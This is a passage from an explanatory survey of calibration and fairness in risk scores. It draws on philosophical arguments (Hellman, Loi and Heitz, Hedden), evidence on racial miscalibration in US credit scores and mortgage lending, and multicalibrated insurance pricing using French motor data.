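Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is about what to believe, while fairness is mostly about what to do. A doctor may believe that a baby who was in a room with a bat almost certainly does not have rabies, but still treat the baby because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should hold him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. In both examples, the right action depends on how harmful each error would be as well as on the probability.

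Her main example is a medical test for two groups of 100 people, the Greens and the Blues:

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| People who are sick | 66 | 38 |
| Positive results that are correct | 75% | 76% |
| Sick people whom the test detects | 91% | 42% |
| Healthy people with a negative result | 41% | 92% |

A doctor can trust a positive result equally in both groups, but the test misses most sick Blues and gives most healthy Greens a false positive. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. If wrongly detaining someone is worse than wrongly releasing them, a court should give the two errors the same relative weight for every race.

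However, unequal ratios between groups do not show that a decision-maker weighs errors unequally. In the loan example with risks of 5% and 30%, the ratio is 0.26 in group A and 1.28 in group B, although the lender applies the same 10% cutoff to accurate scores. Hellman acknowledges this limitation, which arises because error rates include people about whom the evidence is much stronger or weaker than at the cutoff. She treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate the data and its history, which is weaker than requiring equal error rates.

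Her separation of belief from action also fits approvals better than prices, because a miscalibrated score may not change an approval decision, while every error in a price changes what people pay.

### Fairness that depends on the use of the score

Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the score. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination. To count as wrongful discrimination, a practice must, among other things, treat members of a group worse because they belong to it and leave the group worse off.

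In one example, a website tells Ann and Bob how likely they are to enjoy a film. Each gains one unit from a film they like and loses one from a film they dislike, so they should watch if the probability is above 50%. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Bob trusts them and makes worse choices than Ann, so the website discriminates against men. Equal error rates would not protect him. Suppose men and women watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but men had a 10% chance of liking theirs and women had a 40% chance. The average loss per film is 0.8 units for men and 0.2 for women.

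In the second example, a judge starts with calibrated risk scores and uses different cutoffs for men and women, so that the same share of harmless defendants (those who would not reoffend) stays in prison in each group. The labels "high risk" and "low risk" are then not calibrated by sex. If the only harm that counts is imprisoning a harmless person, harmless men and women are equally badly off on average, so Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge does not discriminate.

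The film example is the more convincing of the two. In the judge's court, a defendant whose risk lies between the two cutoffs goes free or stays in prison depending on sex. The definition does not capture this because it compares the groups' average positions. Loi and Heitz also note that if the average includes defendants who would reoffend, different base rates can make the expected harm unequal again.

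*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) generalizes the idea that the right standard depends on the use. In its framework, the standard depends on which people have an equal claim to a benefit, how much each outcome benefits them, and what distribution between groups is just. Group calibration, in the form of sufficiency, follows if people with the same score have equal claims, the outcome counts as one unit of benefit, and justice requires equal average benefits. Sufficiency makes sense for approved borrowers. If repaying a loan brings a borrower $400 and defaulting costs $1,200, two groups of borrowers with the same score expect the same average benefit only if they default equally often. Sufficiency is irrelevant for refused applicants, because nobody in either group gets a loan.

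In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that calibration is necessary even in ordinary hiring. He argues that people do not think a lack of calibration there entails unfair bias. For example, an employer might require a degree from all applicants even though graduates from one group perform better than graduates from another. Practice in employment varies, however, and Chouldechova notes that calibration is a widely accepted standard of fairness in psychological and educational testing.

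### Which group gives a score its meaning

Hu's point that people belong to many groups also counts against the claim that a calibrated score means the same for everyone. For a woman with a 10% score, the default rate among people with the same score may be 10% in her racial group, 14% in her age group and 7% in her region. Philosophers call the question of which rate applies to her the reference class problem, and Hu argues that supporters of calibration assume an answer without defending it.

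The objection also applies to other standards that compare groups, including equal error rates, so it does not favour either side. It undermines the promise that such standards treat each individual fairly. A lender still has good reason to check calibration by race, because overestimating risk for a whole racial group can systematically raise its members' prices or keep them from getting loans, whatever the right probability is for any one of them.

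### When base rates reflect past injustice

The broadest objection applies even to accurate scores, because it concerns why the groups' risks differ. Hellman gives the example of Black students who left school early because their schools were inferior. If leaving school early predicts reoffending, a court that uses it to deny parole treats people worse today because others treated them unjustly before. She calls this compounding injustice. In lending, a group may default more often because past discrimination left its members without savings to cover a missed payment. Lenders who use an accurate score then refuse more of them and charge others higher interest, which makes saving even harder.

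A separate problem arises if the recorded base rates are wrong. Hellman cites *Craig v. Boren*, a US Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state argued that young men had higher rates of drunk driving. Justice Brennan thought the arrest figures might be unreliable, because police arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home. Supporters and critics of calibration can agree that a score built on such records needs better data.

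Hedden replies that if the records are right, the remedy should leave the score unchanged. A rush-hour charge for driving in a city reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. Keeping the charge and cutting taxes for low earners is better than weakening the charge. Likewise, a government can pay reparations or change the tax system, and a decision-maker can use different cutoffs for different groups, while the score continues to reflect the true risk.

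The loan example supports this reply. If everyone in group B has a 14% risk of default, the lender loses an average of $320 on each loan to its members. A borrower who gains $400 from repaying and loses $1,200 from defaulting gains $176 on average. Understating the group's risk so that its members get loans would cost the lender more than the borrowers gained, and giving each borrower $320 instead would help them more. The comparison could change if a first loan brought later benefits, such as a better credit history or a home.

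The reply is weaker if nobody pays the grant, since members of group B then get neither the money nor the loan. Hedden concedes that outside remedies may be politically impossible, that the companies that build scores often cannot provide them, and that there is sometimes good reason to change or abandon even a fair algorithm. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, goes further and argues that most definitions of fairness reflect decision-makers' interests, because they define bias as a departure from profit maximization. He proposes measuring how automated decisions change people's welfare across and within groups. The flat 10% score illustrates his point, since calibrating it by group earns the lender $640,000 and ends all lending to group B.

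Even a lender that decides to favour group B has a reason to keep its score calibrated. Subtracting five points from the group's risk scores leads to the same approvals as raising the group's cutoff by five points, but the altered scores would understate the losses the lender should expect and hide the size of the concession from anyone checking whether it helped.

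## Credit scores and mortgage lending

US credit scores are neither calibrated nor balanced between Black and White borrowers, and the two disparities run in opposite directions. Black borrowers fall behind on debts more often than White borrowers with the same score, but among people who keep up their payments, Black borrowers have lower scores on average than White borrowers. Credit bureaus do not record race, so researchers found these disparities by linking credit files to other records.

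### How companies build a credit score and lenders use it

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three main US credit bureaus, collect lenders' reports on most consumer loans. To build a score, a company such as FICO takes a large set of old credit files, notes who fell at least 90 days behind in the following two years, and fits a model that predicts this from the files. It then converts the predictions to a scale, usually from 300 to 850, where higher means less risky. FICO's main competitor is VantageScore, a joint product of the three bureaus.

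Credit score formulas are secret, though the law requires companies to disclose the most important factors. According to *Credit Scores*, the published weights are 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of loan types. The law bars scoring companies from using race, sex, income or address.

Lenders sort borrowers into bands by credit score. The table uses quarterly data from 2006 to 2016 on a panel of one million US households. The last column gives the age-adjusted share of people who opened a credit card soon after a card lender checked their credit file.

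| Band | Score | Share of borrowers | Defaulted within two years | Opened a card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superprime | 781–850 | 24% | 1% | 35% |
| Prime | 661–780 | 36% | 6% | 34% |
| Near prime | 601–660 | 14% | 22% | 30% |
| Subprime | 500–600 | 20% | 44% | 17% |
| Deep subprime | 300–499 | 6% | 68% | 6% |

Scores also affect interest rates. Bakker and colleagues cite average rates on new-car loans of 6.87% for prime borrowers and 9.83% for near-prime borrowers. On a five-year loan of $20,000, a near-prime borrower would pay $28 more a month, or $1,708 more in total. Mortgage lenders also set minimum scores. In 2020 the median score was 743 for White adults and 604 for Black adults, and a score of 604 is too low for a conventional mortgage.

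### Default rates at the same score

Bakker and colleagues linked one credit bureau's files to census responses and federal tax returns for more than 25 million people. Their main sample covers people born between 1978 and 1985, matched to their parents through the tax returns that claimed them as dependants. They took each person's VantageScore 4.0 in 2016 and checked who had fallen at least 90 days behind on a debt by 2020, when the sample was aged 35 to 42.

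At a score of 650, the July 2025 version of the paper gives these rates:

| Group | Fell at least 90 days behind within four years |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 51% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |
| Parents in the lowest fifth of incomes | 54% |
| Parents in the highest fifth of incomes | 43% |
| Parents without a high-school degree | 53% |
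| At least one parent with a bachelor's degree | 43% |

Black members of the sample had an average credit score of 601 in 2020, compared with 701 for White members. This order matches the groups' repayment, but the gap is too small to reflect the full difference in repayment. Bakker and colleagues estimate that the gap would grow from 100 points to about 130 if the score included the predictive information in race.

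The miscalibration is larger at higher scores. It also appears among people who had no late payments on file in 2016, so it does not depend on how the formula treats past delinquencies. The score is designed to predict two years ahead and the study followed people for four years, but the pattern was similar with other time frames and other measures of non-payment, such as being 30 days late.

The gap is widest among people in their twenties, narrows until about age 30 and then stays roughly constant. A simple model of measurement error would produce most of this pattern. Suppose a credit file shows a borrower's true risk plus some random error, and let λ be the share of the variation between files that reflects real differences in risk. In a group with average risk μ, people whose files indicate a risk of x then have an average true risk of

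μ + λ(x − μ).

A credit file predicts any one person's risk imprecisely, so the best estimate is a weighted average of the file's figure and the group's average, with weight λ on the file's figure. If λ is the same in two groups, the estimates for people with identical files differ by (1 − λ) times the difference between the group averages. If those averages are 40 percentage points apart, the gap at a given score is 20 points when λ is 0.5 and 12 points when λ is 0.7. As people borrow and repay, their files become more informative and λ rises. The gap closes completely only if the files become perfect predictors or the group averages become equal.

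#### What the gap means for a lender

Bakker and colleagues set out two assumptions that must hold for a lender to experience these default rates. The borrower must fall behind on the new loan exactly when they fall behind on an existing debt, and the lender must use no information except the score. The first assumption is more plausible for a small loan than for a mortgage, because people may keep paying for their home while leaving a card bill unpaid. Most delinquencies in early adulthood are on credit cards, student loans, and phone, utility or medical bills sent to debt collectors, and few are on mortgages.

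Loan terms could also affect whether borrowers repay, and the study does not measure that effect. But the differences in repayment emerge early. By age 25, 69% of Black adults and 31% of White adults had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit record. The terms of many of those debts, such as phone bills, do not depend on credit scores, so worse loan terms are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

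### Scores among people with the same repayment record

Comparing people with the same outcome reverses the direction of the apparent bias. Among people with no serious delinquency between 2016 and 2020, Black borrowers' scores at the start of the period were on average 71 points lower than White borrowers' scores, a gap wider than the 60-point near-prime band. Hispanic borrowers' scores were 39 points lower than White borrowers', and Asian borrowers' were 9 points higher. People whose parents' incomes were in the lowest fifth had scores 76 points lower than those whose parents' incomes were in the highest fifth.

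Among people who did fall behind, scores were also lower for the same groups, by 40 points for Black borrowers compared with White borrowers and by 56 points for people with the lowest parental incomes compared with those with the highest. With base rates this far apart, no imperfect score could be both calibrated and balanced. Adding information about race to fix the score's calibration would make its balance worse, because it would lower the scores of all Black borrowers, including those who repay.

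Among people with no late payments between 1997 and 2020, Bakker and colleagues found that Black borrowers' scores in 2012 were about 13 points lower than White borrowers'. Much of the 71-point difference therefore seems to come from people who missed payments earlier and later recovered. The remaining 13 points must come from other parts of the file, such as balances, the share of the credit limit in use, and the age of accounts. Parents can improve some of these by adding a child to their credit card as an authorized user, which tends to raise the child's score. Black and Hispanic children were half as likely as White children to have such an account.

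### Whether the formula or the file is at fault

Bakker and colleagues found a similar pattern of miscalibration when they replaced VantageScore with their own prediction of delinquency. They conclude that the cause is the information in credit files, rather than a flaw in VantageScore's formula that a better formula could fix.

This check is weaker than it sounds because the prediction came from a logistic regression that used VantageScore itself as an input, along with balances on credit cards, student loans, car loans and mortgages. The check shows that adding balances does not remove the gap, but not how a formula built from the raw files would perform.

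Older evidence on a different score also supports this conclusion. In a 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Reserve looked for items in credit files that were strongly correlated with both repayment and demographic group, since these could affect groups differently. According to Bakker and colleagues, the Federal Reserve followed about 200,000 credit files from 2003 for 18 months and found that Black borrowers fell behind more often than White borrowers with the same score. That score came from TransUnion data more than a decade older than the VantageScore data in the newer study.

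More financial data might not close the gap either. In the 2025 study, controlling for more than a decade of past and future income explained only 20% of the racial gap in repayment among people with the same credit score. Adding measures of wealth made no difference to the gap. One of the strongest predictors of repayment was the credit score of a person's parents. Delinquency rates differed by about 44 percentage points between people whose parents had the lowest scores and those whose parents had the highest, even after controlling for the income and wealth of both generations. A lender that used parents' scores would predict repayment better, but it would also charge some people more because of their parents' credit histories.

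### Why VantageScore found no bias

VantageScore's *Testing Credit Scoring Models for Statistical Bias* (2018) reached the opposite conclusion about the same score. The company divided scores from 500 to 850 into 17 bands. In each band, it compared the default rates of Black and Hispanic consumers with the overall rate, separately for credit cards and first mortgages. It used a chi-square statistic, which is larger when the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate is harder to explain by chance. None of the 68 statistics exceeded the company's threshold of 8.844, and the company reported no evidence of bias. Its annual assessment for 2023 also included a test for statistical bias (VantageScore, 2023).

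The paper mentions a 95% level, at which the threshold for a single comparison is 3.84, but a Bonferroni correction for 17 bands raises it to 8.844. A modest error spread over many bands can stay below this higher threshold in each band. The 17 statistics for Black consumers add up to 37.0 for credit cards and 34.8 for mortgages. If the score were calibrated in every band, such a total would exceed 27.6 only 5% of the time. The totals for Hispanic consumers, 20.5 and 14.8, are below that level. VantageScore's own figures therefore provide some evidence of a difference for Black consumers, but they do not show its direction or size.

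A larger problem is that VantageScore did not know anyone's race and instead used census data on each person's ZIP code. Suppose borrowers with a score of 650 live in two kinds of area, one 60% Black and the other 10% Black, and everyone else is White. Using the default rates from the linked data, the first area would have a default rate of 55.4% and the second 48.4%. This 7-point difference between areas is half the 14-point difference between Black and White borrowers.

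Bakker and colleagues tested this explanation in the May 2026 revision of their paper. They reproduced the result of a later VantageScore analysis, which also relied on ZIP codes, and found that the ZIP-code method was the main reason the analysis showed no racial bias. This is strong evidence because the competing results are for the same score, and the difference comes from how the analysts measured race.

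FICO's website also has a summary of *Algorithmic Credit Scoring*, a 2021 paper by Siskin, Schmidt and Stephens. The summary describes the FICO Score as free of both "proxy bias and prediction bias" but gives no default rates by group, so it does little to counter the evidence from linked records.

### What a better model can extract from the same files

*Credit Scores* examined how much more accurate existing scores could be. Its model combines a neural network with boosted decision trees, in which each tree corrects errors left by earlier ones. The model used 79 facts from Experian credit files to predict the outcome that a conventional score predicts. To imitate real use, the researchers trained it on one quarter's data and tested it on data from two years later.

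They then sorted borrowers into bands of the same size as the industry's. The model placed 41% of borrowers in a different band from their credit score. This share was highest among borrowers whose score was near-prime, at 70%. The model rated 28% of near-prime borrowers as prime, and 7% of that group defaulted. It rated another 38% as subprime, and 35% of that group defaulted. A lender that relied on the credit score would have treated both groups alike.

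The model's predictions were also close to actual default rates. The paper reports that the gap was at most five percentage points for every combination of the two ratings, but its results include one larger gap, among borrowers with prime scores whom the model rated as subprime. The model predicted that 33% of these borrowers would default, and 26% did.

The paper reports how well each model ranked young, low-income and minority borrowers. It uses the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaults has a worse rating than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The last two columns below, which combine the paper's regression estimates, show how many percentiles people would move in the national ranking if lenders switched to the new model.

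| Group | AUC of credit score | AUC of new model | Move if they repaid | Move if they defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 0.86 | 0.91 | +1.0 | −4.2 |
| Lowest fifth of incomes | 0.74 | 0.86 | +6.1 | −0.7 |
| Under 30 | 0.82 | 0.88 | +2.8 | −1.8 |
| Mostly Black and Hispanic ZIP codes | 0.80 | 0.88 | +2.5 | −3.5 |

One percentile corresponds to about 5.5 points on the credit score, so low-income borrowers who repaid would gain the equivalent of about 33 points. Defaulters and repayers in the low-income group are 7 percentiles apart, a gap that the paper's text includes among the larger losses it describes for defaulters.

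These results show that existing scores rank disadvantaged borrowers less well than they could, but they leave open whether the new model is calibrated by group, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks people. A model could rank the members of every group perfectly and still underestimate one group's risk by ten points.

The gain for minority borrowers is also less certain than the gains for young and low-income borrowers. The researchers repeated the analysis on people they could match to mortgage records, which state the borrower's race. In that sample, Black and Hispanic borrowers moved down by about one percentile relative to others. *Credit Scores* attributes the reversal to mortgage borrowers being an unusually creditworthy group whose scores benefit from having a mortgage. That may be right, but race is also measured differently in the two samples, and the favourable result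 relies on ZIP codes.

### Noisy scores in mortgage lending

A score can be calibrated for a group but noisy, meaning that people with the same score differ widely in true risk. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) focuses mainly on this problem and finds that credit scores are less informative for minority mortgage applicants. According to Bakker and colleagues, the paper shows that thin credit files group minority borrowers who repay reliably together with riskier people.

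Thin files are common among disadvantaged borrowers. *Credit Scores* counts a file as thin if it covers less than ten years or fewer than three types of credit. By this broad definition, 93% of people in the lowest fifth by income had thin files, compared with 39% of everyone else. The share was 64% in mostly Black and Hispanic ZIP codes and 47% elsewhere.

Noise can turn into miscalibration when a lender reads every group's files in the same way. Suppose two groups both have an average risk of 10%, but λ is 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, whose files are noisier. The formula for measurement error then gives:

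| Risk indicated by the file | True average risk, A | True average risk, B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 19% | 16% |

A lender that uses one conversion table for both groups will tend to underpredict B's defaults when a borrower's file looks good and overpredict them when it looks bad. Separate tables would fix the calibration but would not make B's files more informative.

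#### Calibration at the margin of approval

Blattner and Nelson found no evidence of miscalibration by race among marginal mortgage borrowers, the people lenders only just approve. They used variation in the supply of mortgages, which changes who can borrow at a given score. This finding and the 14-point gap between Black and White borrowers in the linked data can both be true.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that mortgage lenders correct for the score's errors by using other information. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups have a score of 650, and the lender can also see their savings:

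| | Applicants with savings (6% risk) | Applicants without savings (16% risk) | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 30 | 9% |
| Group B | 40 | 60 | 12% |

The score is miscalibrated because the average risk at 650 differs between the groups. If the lender approves only applicants whose risk is below 10%, it will lend to those with savings, and 6% of borrowers in each group will default. A study of marginal borrowers would find no miscalibration, but the lender would still approve 70 applicants from group A and 40 from group B.

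Bakker and colleagues cite two other mortgage studies, Bhutta and Canner (2013) and Bayer, Ferreira and Ross (2016), as finding that Black borrowers fell behind more often than White borrowers with similar scores. Those comparisons include many borrowers who were far from the cutoff, so average default rates can differ between groups even if lenders hold marginal applicants to the same standard.

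The finding at the margin should reassure mortgage lenders more than credit-card companies, because mortgage lenders examine each application in detail, while a card company may have little beyond the credit file. Mortgage samples also omit most people with low scores. The gap between Black and White median scores was 79 points among people with a mortgage and 139 points in the full population.

#### What lenders add to the score

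Lenders also make decisions of their own, so a group can be treated unfavourably even when credit scores understate its risk. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Butler, Mayer and Weston that found racial disparities in approvals and interest rates for car loans. The study found no such disparities for the same borrowers in credit cards, where staff have less discretion because algorithms make most decisions. A 2022 study by Bartlett and colleagues found 40% less discrimination among online "fintech" lenders than among traditional ones.

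Miscalibrated scores also make discrimination harder to measure. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found that interest rates were 2.17 percentage points higher in majority-Black ZIP codes than in majority-White ones. The difference fell to 0.72 points after the office controlled for credit scores, income and other factors. Analysts often treat such a remainder as a sign of discrimination, but it could also arise if Black borrowers default more often at the same score and lenders with better information charge them more for that reason alone. Conversely, equal prices at the same score could hide unequal treatment of people with the same true risk.

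An outcome test can avoid this problem by comparing how loans to marginal applicants from different groups turn out. If a lender applies one standard, the applicants it barely approves should be equally profitable in every group. If marginal loans to immigrants earn $300 each and marginal loans to other people earn nothing, the lender must have held immigrants to a higher standard, and it could have increased its profit by approving more of them.

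Bakker and colleagues report that Dobbie and colleagues (2021) found bias against immigrants and older people in lending in the United Kingdom. In the US data, the score's errors instead favour the groups with lower scores. The direction of bias in one country's scores therefore does not reliably indicate who loses from lending elsewhere. However, the UK finding concerns lending decisions and the US finding concerns a score, so they do not show that British credit scores err in the other direction.

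### Who gains from machine learning in mortgages

A more accurate model helps lenders on average, but it lowers some borrowers' ratings. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared logistic regression, the traditional method for predicting mortgage default, with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can detect more complicated patterns. According to *Credit Scores*, the random forest's predictions were more accurate for every group, but Black and White Hispanic borrowers' ratings fell relative to those of White and Asian borrowers. The researchers attributed this to the random forest's greater flexibility.

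To see how accuracy can improve for a group while its ratings fall, suppose a simple model gives everyone a 10.5% risk. A flexible model finds a combination of facts that separates borrowers with a 6% risk from those with a 16% risk. Two groups of equal size contain different shares of each:

| | Share with a 16% risk | Average score, simple model | Average score, flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
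| Group A | 30% | 10.5% | 9% |
| Group B | 60% | 10.5% | 12% |

The flexible model is calibrated for both groups, while the simple model is calibrated for neither. Group B's average predicted risk is higher under the flexible model because the simple model understated it. However, with a 10% cutoff, the 40% of group B whose risk is 6% would get loans under the flexible model but not under the simple one.

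One would expect this from the linked data. If existing scores understate Black borrowers' risk relative to White borrowers' risk, better predictions should lower Black borrowers' average standing while helping those who repay. According to Bakker and colleagues, Fuster and colleagues also found that adding account information would widen the gap between Black and White borrowers' scores.

*Credit Scores* presents its results as a contrast because its model raised the standing of disadvantaged borrowers. But both studies found that machine learning lowered the relative standing of Black and Hispanic people among mortgage borrowers with recorded race, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears. They differ more clearly on whether better methods can make up for thin files. *Credit Scores* found that its model predicted almost as well for thin files as for thick ones, while Blattner and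 Nelson argued that sophisticated models help little because the main problem is the data. The *Credit Scores* result is encouraging for young and low-income borrowers, but part of the improvement may come from comparing a new model with an older commercial formula that had to meet other requirements, such as being easy to explain.

### Several scores for the same mortgage

For decades, most of the US mortgage industry has relied on one family of scores, Classic FICO. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Milliman's *Cracking the tape* (2024) describes the agency's plan to replace Classic FICO with two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. In July 2024 the FHFA announced the publication of historical VantageScores so that others could compare the models.

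The companies disagree about which score is better. The Urban Institute, a research organization, concluded that VantageScore 4.0 was only "marginally better" than Classic FICO at predicting mortgage default. VantageScore's *Missing the Mark* disputes this and says VantageScore 4.0's advantage is clearest at low scores, where most delinquencies occur. FICO objects that VantageScore removed medical debts in collection from its model almost two years after submitting it for approval, so the earlier tests may not describe the current version. Both companies have a commercial interest in which score is judged better, and the score that is more accurate overall may not be better calibrated by group.

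The change to medical debts could affect groups differently, because Black adults are more likely to have debts in collection. Removing a type of debt raises the scores of people who have it, but can make predictions worse if the debt helps to predict default. Summarizing earlier research, Bakker and colleagues report that such reforms increase access to credit overall but leave sizable racial gaps in risk and borrowing terms.

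Competition creates another risk for calibration if lenders can pick a score for each applicant. Suppose two scores each classify applicants as having a 6% or a 14% risk, and applicants fall into four equal groups:

| First score | Second score | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 3% |
| 6% | 14% | 9% |
| 14% | 6% | 9% |
| 14% | 14% | 19% |

Each score is calibrated on its own. Among people to whom the first score gives 6%, for example, the true risks of 3% and 9% average 6%. But if the lender always reports the more favourable score, it will report a 6% risk for three of the four groups, whose combined default rate is 7%, and a 14% risk for the fourth, which defaults at 19%. Overall, the reported scores predict that 8% of borrowers will default, but 10% do.

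Choosing the better of two credit scores understates risk among applicants whose scores differ. If thin or noisy credit files make such differences more common in one group, the practice will understate that group's risk by more. A buyer of mortgages could avoid the problem by requiring lenders to use the same type of score for all their applicants, or by recalibrating the scores on loans for which it knows both.

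## Insurance premiums and payments to health plans

Insurers base their prices on the pure premium, the expected cost of a customer's claims. A driver with a 5% chance of causing $10,000 of damage in a year has a pure premium of $500. Nobody can observe this figure for one person, because the driver either has the accident or doesn't, so insurers estimate it from the claims of customers with similar recorded facts.

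### From expected claims to the price

In *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin distinguish two estimates of the pure premium. The technical premium is the insurer's most accurate estimate, which it keeps for internal use. The commercial premium is what the customer pays, leaving aside taxes, commissions and general expenses. It usually relies on fewer or coarser facts, because the law forbids the use of some facts or the insurer wants a simple price list.

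The gap between the technical and commercial premiums shows which group subsidizes the other. In the earlier example of a flat $500 premium, the technical premiums would be $485 for group A and $560 for group B, so group A subsidizes group B. The insurer needs the technical premiums to track this transfer and to guard against adverse selection. Denuit and colleagues therefore apply fairness standards only to the commercial premium.

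A commercial premium π(X) is autocalibrated if

E[Y | π(X) = p] = p for every premium p,

where Y is the customer's claims. Such a premium cannot vary more between customers than the best possible estimate from the same facts, because it is an average of those estimates. This rules out one common fault of flexible models, which is to charge extreme prices on the strength of chance patterns in old claims.

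### Multicalibrated premiums

Autocalibration permits transfers between groups whose members pay the same premium. To rule them out, Denuit and colleagues add a fairness condition for a sensitive feature S, such as disability, that the insurer may legally use but expects to have to defend:

E[Y | π(X) = p, S = s] = E[Y | π(X) = p, S = s′] for every premium p and all groups s and s′.

This is sufficiency for average claims, so the distribution of claims can still differ between groups. For example, one group may have many small claims and another a few large ones, as long as their averages match at each price. If the premium is also autocalibrated, that average equals the price. Customers who pay p then have expected claims of p in every group, which makes the premium multicalibrated.

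An insurer can correct an existing premium directly by replacing it with the average claims of customers in the same group who had the same premium. It can estimate that average with a separate isotonic regression for each group. In a small group, however, one serious accident can change the estimate substantially.

#### Credibility weighting

Actuaries have long handled thin data by giving a group's own experience more weight as the group grows. Denuit and colleagues adapt this idea. They sort customers into bands by premium and calculate how far claims exceed premiums in each band, both for everyone and for each group. The correction for a group is

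z × (group's own error) + (1 − z) × (error for the whole band), with z = w/(w + c).

Here w is the group's exposure in that band, measured in years of cover, and c is a number the actuary chooses. Suppose c is 500 and claims exceed premiums by $20 for the band as a whole:

| Group | Years of cover | Group's own error | Weight z | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2,000 | $60 | 0.80 | $52 |
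| Small | 100 | $200 | 0.17 | $50 |

The small group's error is more than three times as large, but much of it could be chance, so its correction is slightly smaller.

The procedure adds a fraction of the correction to each premium, sorts the customers again and repeats. Repetition weakens the protection for small groups, because the weight z only slows their correction. After enough rounds, their premiums would still fit their past claims almost exactly, including chance variation. The actuary therefore also has to choose when to stop, and should do so using data that the procedure has not used.

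#### The motor-insurance case study

Denuit and colleagues tested the method on 677,991 French motor liability policies. They predicted the number of claims per year, not their cost. The sensitive feature was vehicle age, split into three groups: up to three years, over three and up to nine, and over nine. They used ten premium bands, added a fifth of the correction at each step, and stopped when no further step would change a group's average premium in any band by more than 1%.

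The original model substantially underpredicted claims in the highest premium bands. Autocalibration removed that pattern but left differences between vehicle ages within each band, which multicalibration then largely removed. The table shows the results on the fifth of the policies set aside for testing. Deviance measures prediction error, so lower is better. The Gini coefficient is meant to show how well the premiums separate customers with many claims from customers with few.

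| Premium | Deviance | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36,311 | 0.578 |
| Autocalibrated | 33,883 | 0.724 |
| Multicalibrated | 33,780 | 0.688 |

Autocalibration accounts for 96% of the improvement in deviance. Multicalibration reduced deviance by only another 0.3%, or by 0.03% when the researchers treated vehicle age as a continuous number. The change in the Gini coefficient is harder to interpret. It rose from 0.578 to 0.722 even with isotonic regression, an autocalibration method that keeps customers in the same order apart from ties and so should hardly change how well the premiums rank them.

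Denuit and colleagues point out that multicalibration made predictions more accurate, although fairness requirements usually make them less accurate. They also prove that, with unlimited data, their direct correction cannot increase the expected error. This holds because the correction lets the premium depend on group membership in a new way, and extra information cannot make predictions worse if there is enough data to use it. The case study may overstate the gain for an insurer that already uses the sensitive feature. The paper lists vehicle age among the original model's inputs in one place but elsewhere describes it as a feature used only for calibration. If the model left it out, part of the improvement came from adding a useful predictor.

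#### The conflict with a ban

The corrected premium, E[Y | π(X), S], generally depends on S. In the example with a flat price of $500, it is $485 for members of A and $560 for members of B. An insurer that may not use group membership cannot charge those prices. European insurers, for example, may not use sex. Denuit and colleagues show that the conflict between the correction and such a ban disappears only if customers who pay the same premium have the same average claims in every group.

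Better data on permitted facts can bring an insurer closer to that exception. If group B costs more only because its members drive further, pricing by recorded mileage would remove the difference without using anyone's group to set the price. Denuit and colleagues also suggest checking calibration for a permitted risk factor that is strongly correlated with the banned trait. This check could show whether the insurer uses the factor responsibly, but it would not establish calibration for the banned trait.

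### Why insurers might owe customers sufficiency

In *Fairness and Risk*, Baumann and Loi (2023) give a moral argument for the fairness condition above. Suppose men and women each pay $800 a year, but the men's expected claims are twice the women's. The men then get twice as much cover for their money. Baumann and Loi compare the insurer to a baker who sells men twice as much bread as women for the same price. They conclude that among customers who pay the same premium, average expected claims should be the same for each group.

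Many actuaries would start from a stricter principle, actuarial fairness, which requires each person's premium to equal that person's risk. Baumann and Loi object that the reference class problem makes this impossible to check. Sufficiency compares groups that pay the same premium, so an insurer can test it with ordinary claims data. It also allows a profit margin, as long as the margin at a given price is the same for every group.

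They reject the two main alternatives. They argue that equal average premiums for every group would be wrong if the groups' average risks differ. The insurer could achieve them only by charging some people more than others with the same risk, or by charging everyone the same price, which would invite adverse selection in a voluntary market. Balance would require equal average premiums across groups among people with the same actual claims. But insurance exists to spread the cost of bad luck, so a driver who has an accident should not, for that reason alone, have paid more than an equally risky driver who did not.

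Baumann and Loi demonstrated the test on the same French motor data. They fitted a model without vehicle age and compared premiums with claims separately for cars under ten years old and older cars. People with newer cars paid too much relative to their claims, and the difference was statistically significant. Adding vehicle age to the model removed the systematic difference and slightly improved the fit. They caution that adding a feature will not always work, for instance if its relationship with claims is not linear.

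The argument assumes private insurance in which low-risk customers have no duty to subsidize high-risk ones. Baumann and Loi accept that health insurance may be different, and many countries require such subsidies there. Compulsory car insurance is a harder case, because people who need to drive cannot refuse a bad price. The bread analogy also has a weakness, since the men in the example receive larger payouts because they cause more damage, and after the claim they are no better off than a woman who had no accident. They do pay less for each dollar of expected loss, which is a real advantage but less obviously a benefit than extra bread.

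### Removing proxy effects

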